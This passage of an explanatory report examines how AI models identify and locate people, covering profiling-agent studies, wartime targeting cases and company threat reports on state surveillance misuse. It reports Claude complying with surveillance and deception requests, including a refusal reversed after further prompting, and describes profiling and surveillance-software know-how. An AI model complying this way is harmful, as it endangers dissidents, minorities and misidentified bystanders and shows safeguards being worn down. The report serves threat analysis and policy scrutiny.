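Writers who have published a lot may be especially easy to recognise. SFist (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7 identified the journalist Kelsey Piper from 125 words of an unpublished column. This is one anecdote about a well-known writer, so it is weak evidence about Irena's case.

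The six strongest configurations with search were right about only 18–45% of all the names they proposed, but about 89–97% of those they marked as highly confident. This makes the models more useful to an attacker, who can discard the doubtful names. However, the same confidence label does not indicate the same accuracy in every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 97% of the time at "Very High" and 44% at "High". DeepSeek-V4 Flash was right 99% of the time at "Very High" with web search and 55% without it.

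### Agents that build a profile

Some agents take a person's name and collect other information about them. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested one such agent on 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part. The agent started with only each person's name and main affiliation, and people then checked by hand every fact it collected.

| Searcher | Facts per person | Accuracy |
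|---|---|---|
| Agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% |
| Agent using GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% |
| Human experts | 15 | 100% |

The human experts took about 18 minutes per person. The agent using Gemini took about 21 minutes, cost under $3, and found six times as much information. But its average profile contained about seven false facts, and the GPT-4.1 version's contained about 21, while the experts' short profiles contained none.

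In a second study, 30 volunteers from more varied backgrounds checked their own profiles. They confirmed 92% of the facts but only 70% of the web addresses. For one volunteer, the agent worked out a weekly commute between two cities and the location of the family home, neither of which appeared in any single source. Chen and colleagues note that their samples were small and that about half the participants were scholars, who have more public information about them than most people. A shift supervisor would probably have a thinner profile, but this case shows that an agent can sometimes work out where someone lives even if nobody has published it.

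### What a wrong link does to someone else

A false link attaches one person's facts to another. Suppose a model links Irena, an engineer on the power company's staff page, to an account that posts from a flat near the tram line, but the account belongs to a primary school teacher who is also called Irena. The officer's file now gives the engineer's job and the teacher's address. Checking the address won't reveal the mistake, because a woman called Irena does live there. Anything else the officer learns about the teacher, such as when she leaves for work, will make the file look more complete.

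Databases of academic authors can also confuse one person with another. *What It Costs to Trust a Source* (2026) warns that a researcher whose profile wrongly includes another person's papers "can inherit a signal that was never theirs", and recommends stronger evidence before drawing conclusions about the person.

Models do not reliably abstain when the evidence is confusing. Wen and Li looked at cases where a search had found the right person but the model did not choose them. In 81.6% of these cases, the model named the wrong person instead. They point out that a defence that only steers an attacker to someone else shifts the harm to that person.

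Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, reported that the chatbot Grok had wrongly named two people as police officers shown in body-camera footage. One of those misidentified called it "incredibly alarming" and feared a witch hunt against people who had no part in the incident.

After an immigration agent shot someone in Minneapolis in January 2026, an AI-generated picture of the masked agent's face spread online with a name. Michigan Public (2026) reported that people directed their anger at no fewer than two uninvolved men with that name, including a gun-shop owner in Missouri and a newspaper publisher. According to the fact-checkers at PolitiFact, the shop owner looked like the generated face, but a court filing indicated that the agent had a different name. Nobody established where the false name came from, so AI may have supplied only the face. The chance resemblance would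 still have made the name easier to believe.

A wrong location can be dangerous even without a name. When models guessed the centre of a city in the GeoText test, a few users happened to live nearby, but so would people who had not written the posts. The Map Room describes a couple in Pretoria who received threats and police visits because a US mapping agency had placed the city's coordinates in their front yard. About a million internet addresses that nobody could locate more precisely pointed to their home.

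In war, a misidentified person may have no chance to object. *The Takhar attack*, Clark's report for the Afghanistan Analysts Network, investigates how US special forces came to kill Zabet Amanullah, a former Taliban commander who had laid down his arms in 2001. The NATO-led force said the dead man was Muhammad Amin, the Taliban's shadow deputy governor of Takhar province, and stood by that identification despite overwhelming evidence that it had killed someone else. People doing intelligence work made this mistake years before today's models existed.

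## How have people been located in recent wars?

In the best-documented recent cases, armed forces located people mainly through hacked devices, phone signals and informants. Public posts may have helped in some cases, but no published evidence shows that a post was decisive. Israel used AI to sort intelligence on Iran's leaders, and the US targeting system in the same war included a general-purpose model. Nobody has shown publicly that a general-purpose model found a named person for an attack.

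### Leaders and the people around them

On 16 June 2025, the fourth day of a war with Israel, Iran's Supreme National Security Council met in a bunker 100 feet under a mountainside in Tehran. The members came in separate cars and without phones. Israeli jets bombed the entrances soon after the meeting began. Everyone inside survived, including the president, Masoud Pezeshkian, but the blasts killed a few guards outside.

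Israel had found the meeting by hacking the phones of bodyguards waiting outside, according to The New York Times' *Targeting Iran's leaders, Israel found a weak link*, which draws on interviews with Israeli and Iranian officials. Iran had already banned many senior officials from using smartphones. It extended the ban to their guards only after a wave of killings on the first day of the war, but someone broke the new rule. Iran had also enlarged the security details for fear of assassins, which gave Israel more phones to track.

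Some guards had posted on social media too. Officials told The New York Times that years of careless phone use, including these posts, played a central role in the killings of scientists and commanders that week. Their account is the clearest sign that open data was used in the campaign, but the article doesn't link any particular post to a death.

To choose which Iranian scientists to kill, Israel cut a list of 400 names to 100, mainly with the help of a nuclear archive that its spy agency, Mossad, had stolen from Iran in 2018. The archive helped to identify the scientists (the "find" step in targeting), and their guards' phones helped to locate them (the "fix" step).

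Another account of these strikes comes from *Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent* (Kang and Mednick, 2026), which cites Iranian lawmakers and an Israeli documentary that credit hacked street cameras with exposing the bunker meeting. Both explanations could be true. The accounts of how Amir Ali Hajizadeh, commander of the aerospace force of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, died on 13 June are harder to reconcile. The New York Times reported that he was sheltering in a bunker with other commanders, but a former Israeli officer quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran’s leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (2026) described a strike that Israel adjusted as he moved from an office to a nearby apartment.

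Israel killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February 2026, the first day of a second, larger war. Michigan Public reported that, according to a senior Israeli defence official, he had been located through hacked traffic cameras. The two people who spoke to Kang and Mednick said the cameras were one of several sources. One camera showed where people parked near the leadership compound, and algorithms helped work out people's addresses, their routes to work and who protected them.

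Israel probably relied on an informant or an intercepted message, rather than cameras, to time the attack. It had been monitoring Khamenei's meetings with his closest advisers for most of a year, and learned at the last minute that one had moved from the evening to the morning. A street camera can confirm that cars have arrived, but it is less likely to reveal that a meeting has been rescheduled. The US Central Intelligence Agency had human intelligence on Khamenei, according to the Financial Times report summarised in Berman's *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination*.

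Israeli officials said a new, classified AI platform searched all this material for clues to leaders' movements. One Israeli source called the wider system a "target production machine", ABC15 reported. Raz Zimmt, a former member of Israeli military intelligence, said AI let Israel exploit data that "was always available but was previously impossible to process". This fits Anthropic's prediction that large intelligence services would start to make full use of the data they already hold. But it is not publicly known whether the platform includes a language model, or which leaders Israel would have missed without it. The officials who praise the platform may also want Iran's surviving leaders to believe that hiding is pointless.

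The intelligence sometimes failed. In early March, Israel bombed a building in the city of Qom where it expected dozens of clerics to meet to choose Khamenei's successor, but they had met online. An Israeli defence official said the aim had been to stop the meeting, not to kill the clerics.

Even when the location is correct, a strike can kill other people. Airwars, which documents civilian harm in wars, records that a young man died in an alleged Israeli strike on a Tehran apartment complex in June 2025. One of Khamenei's advisers lived there and survived. The strike on Khamenei's compound reportedly killed his daughter-in-law and granddaughter.

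The closest public link between a general-purpose model and an operation against a named person is the US capture of Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro. According to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), reports after the capture indicated that Pentagon leaders had planned the mission with Anthropic's tools, including its Claude models. The article doesn't suggest that Claude located Maduro, and planning a raid can involve many other tasks.

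### Soldiers' phones and running routes

One minute after midnight on New Year's Day 2023, Ukrainian rockets hit a school that Russian troops were using as a barracks in occupied Makiivka. Russia said 89 soldiers died and blamed the strike on their phone calls home, according to Michigan Public's *Russia says 89 soldiers were killed in Ukrainian attack* (2023). If that explanation is right, Ukraine located them by intercepting their phone signals, not by using open sources.

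Oleh Zhdanov, a Ukrainian military analyst, gave a different explanation. He said the school had been a known Russian garrison since 2014, and Ukraine acted when it noticed reservists gathering there. If so, the phones may only have confirmed that the building was full. Russia's version also suited the commanders who had put so many soldiers in one building. One pro-Russian blogger blamed whoever had made the men "easy targets".

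The killing of Stanislav Rzhitsky in July 2023 is more likely to have involved open data. Rzhitsky, a former submarine commander who had become a mobilisation official in the Russian city of Krasnodar, was jogging in a park when a gunman shot him. Baza, a Russian news channel on Telegram, suggested that the killer had used the running app Strava. It reported that Rzhitsky regularly posted his runs and almost always took the same route, according to Meduza's *Killed former submarine commander in Krasnodar could have been tracked through Strava* (2023).

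A Strava account in Rzhitsky's name showed a regular circuit through that park, but CNN could not confirm that the account was genuine (*Russian commander killed while jogging may have been tracked on Strava app*). Russia's Investigative Committee said the killer accepted the task in October 2022, then watched Rzhitsky and studied his daily routine. A Russian court later sentenced a Ukrainian man, Sergei Denysenko, to 25 years in prison (The Moscow Times, *Russian Court Jails Ukrainian Man Over Ex-Submarine Commander’s Murder*, 2024). Ukraine's military intelligence chief denied that his agency was involved.

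The killer could have learned where Rzhitsky would be on a given morning from a public running log, from watching the park for a few mornings, or both. Neither method requires AI, since a person can spot a repeated route on a map in seconds.

Hacked cameras have exposed soldiers as well. Israeli media reported that Hamas used such cameras to monitor army patrols before its attack of 7 October 2023, according to Kang and Mednick.

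### What the Pentagon said about bought location data

In May 2026, the technology site Techdirt claimed in a headline that enemies were using data brokers' location data "To Target And Kill U.S. Troops". The claim gets weaker closer to its source. The article, *Enemies Are Exploiting Unregulated Data Broker Location Data* (2026), relied on a Reuters report, which used the words "target or surveil" and didn't mention any deaths from the practice. Reuters relied on a letter from 14 members of Congress, led by Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Pat Harrigan. The members relied on one answer from US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs US forces in the Middle East.

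In reply to a question from Wyden's office, CENTCOM (2026) said it had received "multiple threat reports" about adversaries exploiting commercial location data "to target or surveil" US personnel in the region. CENTCOM didn't name an adversary, an attack or a casualty, or mention AI.

The lawmakers presented this as the first confirmation that adversaries were using such data against US troops in an active war zone (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Foreign Adversaries Are Using Commercial Location Data to Target U.S. Servicemembers*, 2026). That is a fair reading if the threat reports were accurate, which outsiders can't check. The lawmakers also warned that the data can help an enemy aim missiles, drones and roadside bombs, but did not say that it had.

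Later reporting added detail without connecting the data to an attack. Financial Times' *US military smartphones targeted through roaming and ad tech* (2026) describes two kinds of tracking:

- Someone sent waves of requests to Middle Eastern phone networks to locate particular phones that were roaming there. At least some of the blocked requests came from an Iranian operator, according to a researcher who reviewed the data. This abuses access to the phone system, so the information is neither open nor bought.
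- A US official believed that actors linked to Iran had used commercial advertising databases to track phones in Iraqi Kurdistan. Another account suggested that the purpose was to identify hotels where US government staff and contractors were staying.

Iran and allied militias hit several hotels during the war and injured some US personnel and contractors, but they could have chosen those hotels without data tracking. A public spending database listed contracts for the US defence department to use the Crowne Plaza in Manama, Bahrain, which a missile hit. Some personnel had left hotel reviews and Facebook posts during their deployments. A US official told the newspaper that any claim that data tracking played a significant role in the attacks was "a departure from the facts". The military has an obvious interest in denying it, but the experts the newspaper consulted also wanted more investigation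 before attributing any attack to tracking.

The advertising ID is a code that lets companies recognise the same phone across many apps. The main US military services now disable it on government phones, but in September Wyden and Harrigan (2026) asked the Pentagon's inspector general why location data from military sites was still on sale. One possibility they raised is that it all comes from personal phones, which CENTCOM doesn't ban in its region.

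Ordinary software can count the phones in a hotel, so bought data can be dangerous without a language model. More evidence exists of AI being used to track equipment. The Chinese firm MizarVision uses AI on Western and Chinese data to catalogue activity at US bases in the Middle East and count specific aircraft and missile defences, according to a Washington Post description quoted by Lawfare. This locates units and hardware, not named people, although anyone who knows where a soldier's unit is also knows roughly where the soldier is.

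### Footage that could guide the next strike

A video posted after an attack can show the attacker what the weapon hit. In July 2026, a US service member wearing camera glasses recorded soldiers running for shelter during a deadly Iranian attack on an air base in Jordan, and the video reached Instagram. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, warned in a letter to troops that the footage showed where and how the person had reached a bunker.

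Cooper argued that Iran often can't tell whether a missile missed by 50 metres or struck a crowded building, but that it can find out from posts and news reports. According to the letter, which Air Force Times reported, detailed disclosures could prompt a second, far more destructive wave of attacks. Cooper didn't identify a later strike that Iran had aimed using a video.

Gulf governments have applied similar reasoning to civilians, barring residents from filming Iranian strikes. The United Arab Emirates arrested dozens of people for sharing videos. Muhanad Seloom, a security scholar in Doha, told Kang and Mednick that the bans reflect both a fear that Iran's military could exploit the footage and a wish to protect the countries' reputations. If he is right, the arrests are poor evidence that civilian videos have caused deaths.

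### Journalists

The best-established case of a government locating journalists to kill them predates today's AI models. In February 2012, Syrian artillery killed Marie Colvin, an American reporter for The Sunday Times, and the French photographer Rémi Ochlik in a makeshift media centre in the besieged city of Homs. A US federal court ruled in 2019 that Syrian officials had planned the bombardment to kill the journalists inside. Colvin's live broadcasts had revealed that she was in the city. According to evidence in the case, the government located the building through an informant and intercepted satellite signals. Syria did not defend itself in court, so the evidence went unchallenged.

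The killing of Issam Abdallah, a Reuters journalist, is more contested. Israeli tank fire killed him in southern Lebanon in October 2023 as he filmed with colleagues from other outlets. Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom organisation, concluded that the fire had targeted the group, who were clearly identifiable as press. Israel denies targeting journalists. Either way, the group was standing on an open hillside, so the gunners didn't need phone records or online posts to locate them.

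### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, Tomahawk missiles hit a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Reported death tolls range from 150 to 175, and at least 123 of the dead were children. US officials said an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible, according to New York Times reporting cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

The military had the correct coordinates for the school but an outdated description of the building. It had once belonged to the Iranian base next door, but a fence had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change, so the building became a target, according to Defense One. The same kind of mistake can happen with a named person. If an enemy's file still listed Irena at a flat she had left two years earlier, the error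 would endanger whoever lived there now.

AI's part in the Minab strike is disputed. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the US military used a targeting platform called Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times what had been possible before. Defense One argues that Maven let targeting move faster than people could check it. But the mistake was about ten years old, and staff compile target databases before a war as well as during it. Somebody could have caught the mistake in peacetime, so speed is at most part of the explanation.

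Claude was embedded in Maven and used daily across most parts of the military, according to a Washington Post report carried in The News International as *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). Defense One describes Claude as an add-on that helps other modules work together and makes the system easier to operate, and says it doesn't directly recommend targets. Much of Maven is older than any large language model. Neither account shows that Claude put the school on the list or had the information to take it off.

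In September, Bloomberg reported on an unreleased Pentagon review of a strike on an Iranian school. The review listed overreliance on AI as a contributing factor, alongside flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staffing cuts. Better software would still have relied on the outdated images. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the review's findings, but its headline mentions only AI.

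### How often open data or AI made the difference

| Attack | What reportedly gave the location | Part played by open data | Reported part of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homs media centre, 2012 | Informant, intercepted signals | Broadcasts revealed the city | None |
| Makiivka barracks, 2023 | Phone signals, or a known garrison | None shown | None |
| Rzhitsky, 2023 | Surveillance, perhaps a running app | Possibly decisive | None |
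| Abdallah, 2023 | Direct sight | None shown | None |
| Tehran bunker, 2025 | Hacked phones or cameras | Guards' posts, value unknown | None |
| Khamenei, 2026 | Hacked cameras, spies, other sources | None shown | Classified platform |
| Gulf hotels, 2026 | Unknown | Possibly decisive | None |
| Minab school, 2026 | Outdated military records | None shown | Maven, which included Claude |

Open data might have been decisive in two of these eight attacks, but nobody has proved it in either case. A general-purpose model is known to have been part of the targeting system in one attack, where the target was a building. Half of the attacks took place before 2024, when the models could do much less, so they are weak evidence of what an army could do with a model now.

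The record probably understates the role of open data, because reading a public post leaves no trace that the victim could find, while hacking a phone may. Officials, who usually speak anonymously, also choose what to reveal, and an intelligence service that says it found someone through a hacked camera may be protecting a spy. Armies that have been attacked also have reasons to blame a soldier's phone.

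Official inquiries could settle some of these questions, but governments often keep them secret or leave them unfinished. In July 2026, members of Congress were still demanding the Pentagon's findings on the Minab strike (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). That month, three sources said commanders had not yet ordered a standard review of the intelligence behind the strike (CNN, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, 2026). AI companies can report misuse that they detect on their own services, but they can't see what an army does with an open-weight model on its own computers.

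## What have governments and armed groups asked AI models to do?

People working for governments have asked AI models to turn chat logs into files on individuals, suggest whom the police should watch, find out where protesters will gather, and write surveillance software. In at least one case, they used a model to locate particular people. None of the cases below includes evidence that someone was attacked or detained because of a model's answer, but AI companies rarely learn what happens after a model answers.

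The fullest account is Anthropic's threat report of September 2026, which covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes the cases Anthropic found most notable or novel, so they aren't typical. All the surveillance cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, and none involved its Mythos models, which did best in the company's tests of geolocation and account linking.

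Nearly all the users in the surveillance cases worked for or with a state. The closest thing to an armed group in the report is a cell in northern Yemen, which used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, not to look for people.

### Recruiting informants in Syria

Someone working in Chinese used Claude to look for informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria. The user wanted to pay people with access to the fighters' units to report on them. Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim minority from Xinjiang, in western China, and some had recently joined the new Syrian army. The Chinese government considers their units terrorist organisations.

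The user had already used other tools to copy messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone could join these groups, so some of the material may not have been open-source. Claude turned the messages into Chinese-language records, matched identities across platforms and mapped people's connections. It also picked out people who might be easy to pressure because they were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned. The user was particularly interested in people with relatives still in Xinjiang. Anthropic points out that using relatives as leverage works only with the help of security services inside China.

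Claude then helped the user, who spoke no Arabic, contact the candidates. It scored them on how approachable they seemed, drafted messages in Syrian dialect for a recruitment effort that lasted several days, and translated the replies as they arrived. It also played the role of an Arabic-speaking expert who checked the deception for mistakes.

The user also had Claude locate specific individuals and Uyghur businesses in Syria. This is the clearest disclosed example of a state-linked user getting a general-purpose model to locate people in a country with active armed groups. But Anthropic doesn't say what evidence Claude used or how accurate the locations were, so we can't tell from this case whether the accuracy measured in tests carries over to real targets.

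Claude declined several requests, including some for covert interrogation and for large numbers of fake personas. Anthropic banned the accounts. It thinks, with low confidence, that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security. It also suspects that the user was preparing the results for a case officer, but doesn't report whether anyone agreed to become an informant.

### Ten citizens and a march in Vancouver

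Another set of accounts belonged to users linked to Chinese police and state security offices. Their work was "stability maintenance", the Communist Party's term for suppressing unrest and dissent.

A user linked to a police academy asked Claude to produce a weekly stability report. Claude refused at first but complied after further prompting. Its guidance named ten private citizens for "control", which could mean stopping them from filing a petition, summoning them for a coercive interview, or closely monitoring their movements and communications.

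The police could presumably find these people's addresses easily. A state that keeps records on its citizens mainly needs help choosing whom to look at, and Claude gave that help here. Intercepting petitioners also requires prediction, because officers have to reach them before they file a complaint. Anthropic doesn't say whether the police already knew of the ten people or acted on the list.

A local state security bureau used Claude to watch people abroad. Claude produced daily briefings on dissidents and human rights organisations. The bureau also asked it for details of upcoming events, including the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, the venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey, and film screenings by the Oslo Freedom Forum, a human rights conference. Anthropic considers this the most serious part of the case.

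Organisers have to publish most of these details, including where a march starts, so that people can join. Anyone who has the details can send someone to photograph the crowd. The photographer doesn't need to know in advance who will come, so attendees get little protection from keeping their own accounts private.

The third user, a city's cyber police unit, connected Claude to software that queried a government surveillance database and wrote daily reports on sensitive incidents. It also tracked the account of Li Ying, a dissident abroad known as "Teacher Li" who publishes protest footage from China.

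Anthropic banned all these accounts. It acknowledges that in one of the three operations Claude had complied over many sessions without any intervention. By the time of the bans, the state security bureau had written its workflow into a staff manual. The manual's instructions would probably work with another company's model after small changes.

### Profiles of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora

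An Iran-linked user built an automated system that used Claude to profile hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora. The targets included people inside and outside the Israeli government, and Jewish organisations abroad. The user already had a list of targets, and the system added open-source information to it.

This closely resembles the profiling experiment by Chen, Zhang and colleagues. Their Gemini agent would take just over a week to profile 500 people one after another, at a cost of less than $1,500. Anthropic doesn't give the real system's cost or error rate.

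Anthropic reports no refusals in this case. It also doesn't say whether the profiles included home addresses, who received them, or whether anyone on the list came to harm. The user was also disguising a program that steals passwords from Windows computers, so the profiles may have been meant to help with hacking. But a file that lists someone's job, colleagues and habits would be just as useful for planning to attack that person.

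### Names from photo captions

Another Iran-linked user studied US naval forces in the region. With Claude's help, the user built a program that compiled public information into what Anthropic calls targeting handbooks. The material included:

- a roster of US personnel taken from the captions of public military photographs
- the identification codes that ships and aircraft broadcast
- scripts for searching commercial satellite images
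- a list of public websites that revealed naval movements.

The user also had Claude catalogue known security flaws in ships' communications and control equipment.

The captions worked much like the staff page of Irena's power company, except that the workplace was a ship whose movements others could follow. A caption also goes out of date once the sailor moves to another post.

A ship's crew list would probably be more useful for sending deceptive emails to the crew, threatening their families, or finding them ashore than for aiming a missile at the ship, which can be done without knowing who is aboard.

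Anthropic reports no refusals in this case either. It banned the account and shared what it knew with government authorities. It hasn't reported that Iran's armed forces received the handbooks, and it hasn't publicly connected the handbooks to an attack.

### Building surveillance software

Many users asked for software instead of answers about people. The account behind the naval handbooks, for example, also used Claude to design parts of an Iranian surveillance platform that combined number-plate recognition with the interception of phone identifiers.

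Two other Iranian units, which Anthropic links to paramilitary and domestic security agencies, ran 16 accounts between them. One unit claimed to have monitored and profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. It used Claude to build a web interface for a case-management system. Each person's file held their national ID number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and had a tab marked "action". The other unit, based in Qom, had Claude write tools for identifying people from their phone numbers and messaging accounts. It also built a browser extension, disguised as a prayer-times utility, that collected identities from social networks. Claude refused explicit requests to profile people but helped with much of the software.

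In Mali, a consultant working with the state intelligence service used Claude to build most of a national surveillance platform called Lakana 360. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks and collects call records, text messages and voice calls. The public has no access to this data, so collecting it is interception rather than OSINT. The platform can produce a dossier on any phone number without a warrant. Claude helped design the software but didn't analyse the intercepts. Anthropic's ban ended the consultant's work with Claude but didn't shut down the platform, which runs on local models.

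In a Russian espionage case, a group used AI mainly for hacking. The case resembles the wartime killings in Iran, where attackers found people through hacked phones and cameras. The group broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels. It combined hotel records with data from guests' devices to identify people connected with Ukraine, including officials and drone makers. It also accessed live camera streams. Anthropic notes that Microsoft's threat researchers described the hotel method in July 2026, which gives this account some outside support.

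Freelance developers in Russia used Claude to write software for a drone swarm meant to find soldiers, regardless of who they were. They tested the software in simulation and partly on real circuit boards. It included a module for finding enemy drone operators from their control signals. The onboard model could select a "person" as a target and order a detonation without human approval.

### What OpenAI's models gave away

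Most of the requests that OpenAI has disclosed are smaller. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes one user who asked ChatGPT to identify the funding sources of an X account that criticised the Chinese government, and another who asked it to identify the organisers of a petition in Mongolia. Both users appeared to have links to Chinese government bodies. OpenAI says its models returned only public information, which did not identify the funding sources or the organisers.

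It is only limited reassurance that the model returned public information alone, because every successful OSINT investigation does the same. The tests of account linking show how often public information is enough to name someone. OpenAI doesn't say whether the model withheld identifying details or found none. If it found none, the organisers were safe because they had been careful, and a more capable model might still identify them.

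A third user asked for help with a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and give early warning of travel by Uyghurs the authorities considered high-risk. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had built it. The company called its findings a "limited snapshot" and thought they reflected individual users more than institutions adopting its models. Less than a year later, Anthropic described a state security bureau with its own AI manual. Chinese agencies may have become more organised in the meantime, or the two companies may have observed different offices.

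OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) described users, probably in China, who asked ChatGPT about US citizens, including Voice of America hosts, and about the locations of federal offices. ChatGPT answered from public sources. The users also drafted emails inviting US officials and analysts to paid consultations, which looked like an attempt to recruit them. One user uploaded screenshots of an American's LinkedIn profile so that ChatGPT could personalise the message to that person, who was in Shanghai. OpenAI couldn't tell whether the users had sent the emails, and found no evidence that anyone had replied.

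Li Ying, the dissident whom the Chinese cyber police unit tracked, also appears in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). A group of accounts asked ChatGPT for public information about him and for comments insulting him. The model refused to write the insults, but OpenAI does not mention it refusing the request for information. For a dissident with enemies in a security service, an organised file of public information is probably more dangerous than insults.

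The same report describes a user who wanted a concept for a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons". ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but none on collecting it. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, OpenAI's most recent disclosure, from October 2026, concerns propaganda spread through fake journalists and a think tank.

### Google's cases: finding an inbox

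In the cases Google has disclosed, attackers usually wanted to break into someone's computer or email, so they needed the person's online address more than their physical location. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes an unidentified group that used Gemini to look for account credentials and email addresses. Soon afterwards, the group sent deceptive emails to all those accounts in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. This is one of the few disclosed cases in which investigators could link a model's use to a later attack on the same targets.

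In another case from that edition, a China-based group called Temp.HEX used Gemini and other AI tools to compile detailed information on individuals, including some in Pakistan. The group's later campaign included similar targets in Pakistan, but Google did not see it attack anyone as a direct result of the research.

In its May report, Google Threat Intelligence Group said that someone had tried to learn the exact make and model of a high-value target's computer by asking an AI model to find pictures of the target using it. Google warns that attackers often collect such details before they prepare an attack on a specific device.

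Google's assessment of how hackers use AI has changed quickly. In February it had seen no breakthrough that fundamentally altered the threat, but in May it described attackers using AI on an "industrial scale". Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, reported in September that criminals and states were increasingly using AI to automate and expand their attacks. By November, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a move from basic prompting to groups of agents that work autonomously. These assessments are about hacking, but the same kind of agent can collect information about people.

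### How much did the models add?

Uplift here means the extra harm that AI made possible. In its threat report, Anthropic looks for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Estimating uplift requires some idea of what the users could already do.

| Case | Work the model took over | What the user already had |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghurs in Syria | Translation, analysis, drafting | Messages from over 100 groups |
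| Chinese security offices | Report writing, choosing targets | Police powers, a surveillance database |
| Israel and the diaspora | Research on each person | A list of targets |
| US naval forces | Research, programming | Nothing reported |
| Iranian units | Programming, sorting tweets | A central case-management system |
| Mali | Most of the engineering | A state client |

AI models help most clearly with language. The user in the Syrian case could not have kept up a conversation in Syrian dialect without help, and hiring an interpreter would have meant sharing the secret with another person. Chinese state security surely employs Arabic speakers, so if the user was a contractor, the model probably mattered more to them than to the state as a whole.

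Anthropic says a Chinese office that collects intelligence on religious groups now uses AI to produce thousands of investigations a month, work that once occupied many teams of analysts. Its detailed account covers a single operator, who ran four lines of work on targets ranging from Catholic cardinals and Tibetan Buddhist groups to private citizens. Anthropic doesn't say how many analysts the office had before, so outsiders can't calculate how much labour AI saved.

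The number of files is also a poor measure of their quality. Profiles from the better of Chen, Zhang and colleagues' two agents contained an average of seven false statements each. If the office produced 3,000 profiles a month at that error rate, it would add 21,000 false statements to its records monthly. One office could not check them all, and some would cast suspicion on the wrong person.

The time saved is easier to estimate in one of the Iranian cases. A unit used Claude in an analysis of 155,216 tweets that picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. Someone who spent five seconds on each tweet would need about 27 working days to read them all. The actual saving may be smaller, because ordinary software can map who replies to whom without anyone reading the tweets, and a security service may already have known the most prominent of the 39.

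The Malian platform might be the strongest case of uplift, since one consultant did work that would normally take a team of engineers. But governments can also buy surveillance systems. Anthropic banned an account that was using Claude to build a product for profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf. It connects the account to S2T, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance company. A model may save a wealthy government the price of such a product without giving it a new capability, while poorer governments would gain more.

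Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, takes a similar view of state surveillance in general. He thinks AI makes it cheaper and more efficient but doesn't fundamentally change whom governments target (Sabin, 2026, *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*). Nearly all the surveillance cases involved communities that the same governments had pursued for years.

Even so, by the cost argument, cheaper analysis could expose more of the ordinary members of those communities. The ten people named for control and the hundreds of profiles in the Israeli case fit this pattern but don't prove it, because China and Iran were watching private citizens long before language models existed.

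Other evidence suggests that well-staffed agencies can manage without any particular model. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who later became prime minister, but the model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI concluded that the wider effort had at least hundreds of staff and used Chinese models on its own computers. The user also claimed the teams had built a website publishing personal details of more than 20 dissidents. OpenAI had linked a site of the same name to Chinese operations in 2024, so the doxxing did not depend on the newer models.

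OpenAI's earlier report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that users were fitting AI into their existing ways of working rather than designing new ones around it. The security company Recorded Future (2026) expects Iran to do much the same, using AI where it can to make its existing forces more efficient.

The cases support the claim that AI saved labour and, in Syria, let someone work in a language they didn't speak. They don't show that any government found a person it could not have found without AI, and no company has compared the same operation with and without a model.

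### What the companies can't see

The companies write these reports themselves, choose which cases to publish, and have a commercial interest in appearing vigilant. OpenAI also uses its reports to argue for what it calls democratic AI, which gives it a reason to emphasise Chinese misuse.

Outsiders can check a few of the details. The product that Anthropic attributes to S2T matches one that the journalism network Forbidden Stories described in 2023, based on a leaked brochure. OpenAI found posts online that matched the campaign against Takaichi. Anthropic offers no comparable outside evidence for the Iranian profiles or the naval handbooks.

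A company also sees only the part of an operation that passes through its own models. In the Syrian case, the user collected the messages elsewhere and may have continued the conversations elsewhere after the ban. OpenAI has found users combining several companies' models, so each company may see too few of the requests to understand their purpose. Klein told Sabin that some users moved to open-source models when Anthropic's safeguards or bans became too inconvenient.

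The published cases therefore overrepresent users who were careless or who wanted an American model enough to risk exposure. They also leave out armed forces that use a model under contract, because companies don't count authorised work as misuse. If the number of cases rises from one report to the next, more governments may be misusing the models, or the companies may have become better at catching them.

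## How do stalkers and lone attackers benefit from the same abilities?

AI models can help a stalker turn a name or photograph into an address, just as they can help an intelligence officer. In the best-documented killing of this kind, in 1999, a man bought a woman's details from an online broker before killing her. Chatbots now give some of the same help at little or no cost, but nobody has a good count of how many stalkers have used it.

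### What a stalker already knows

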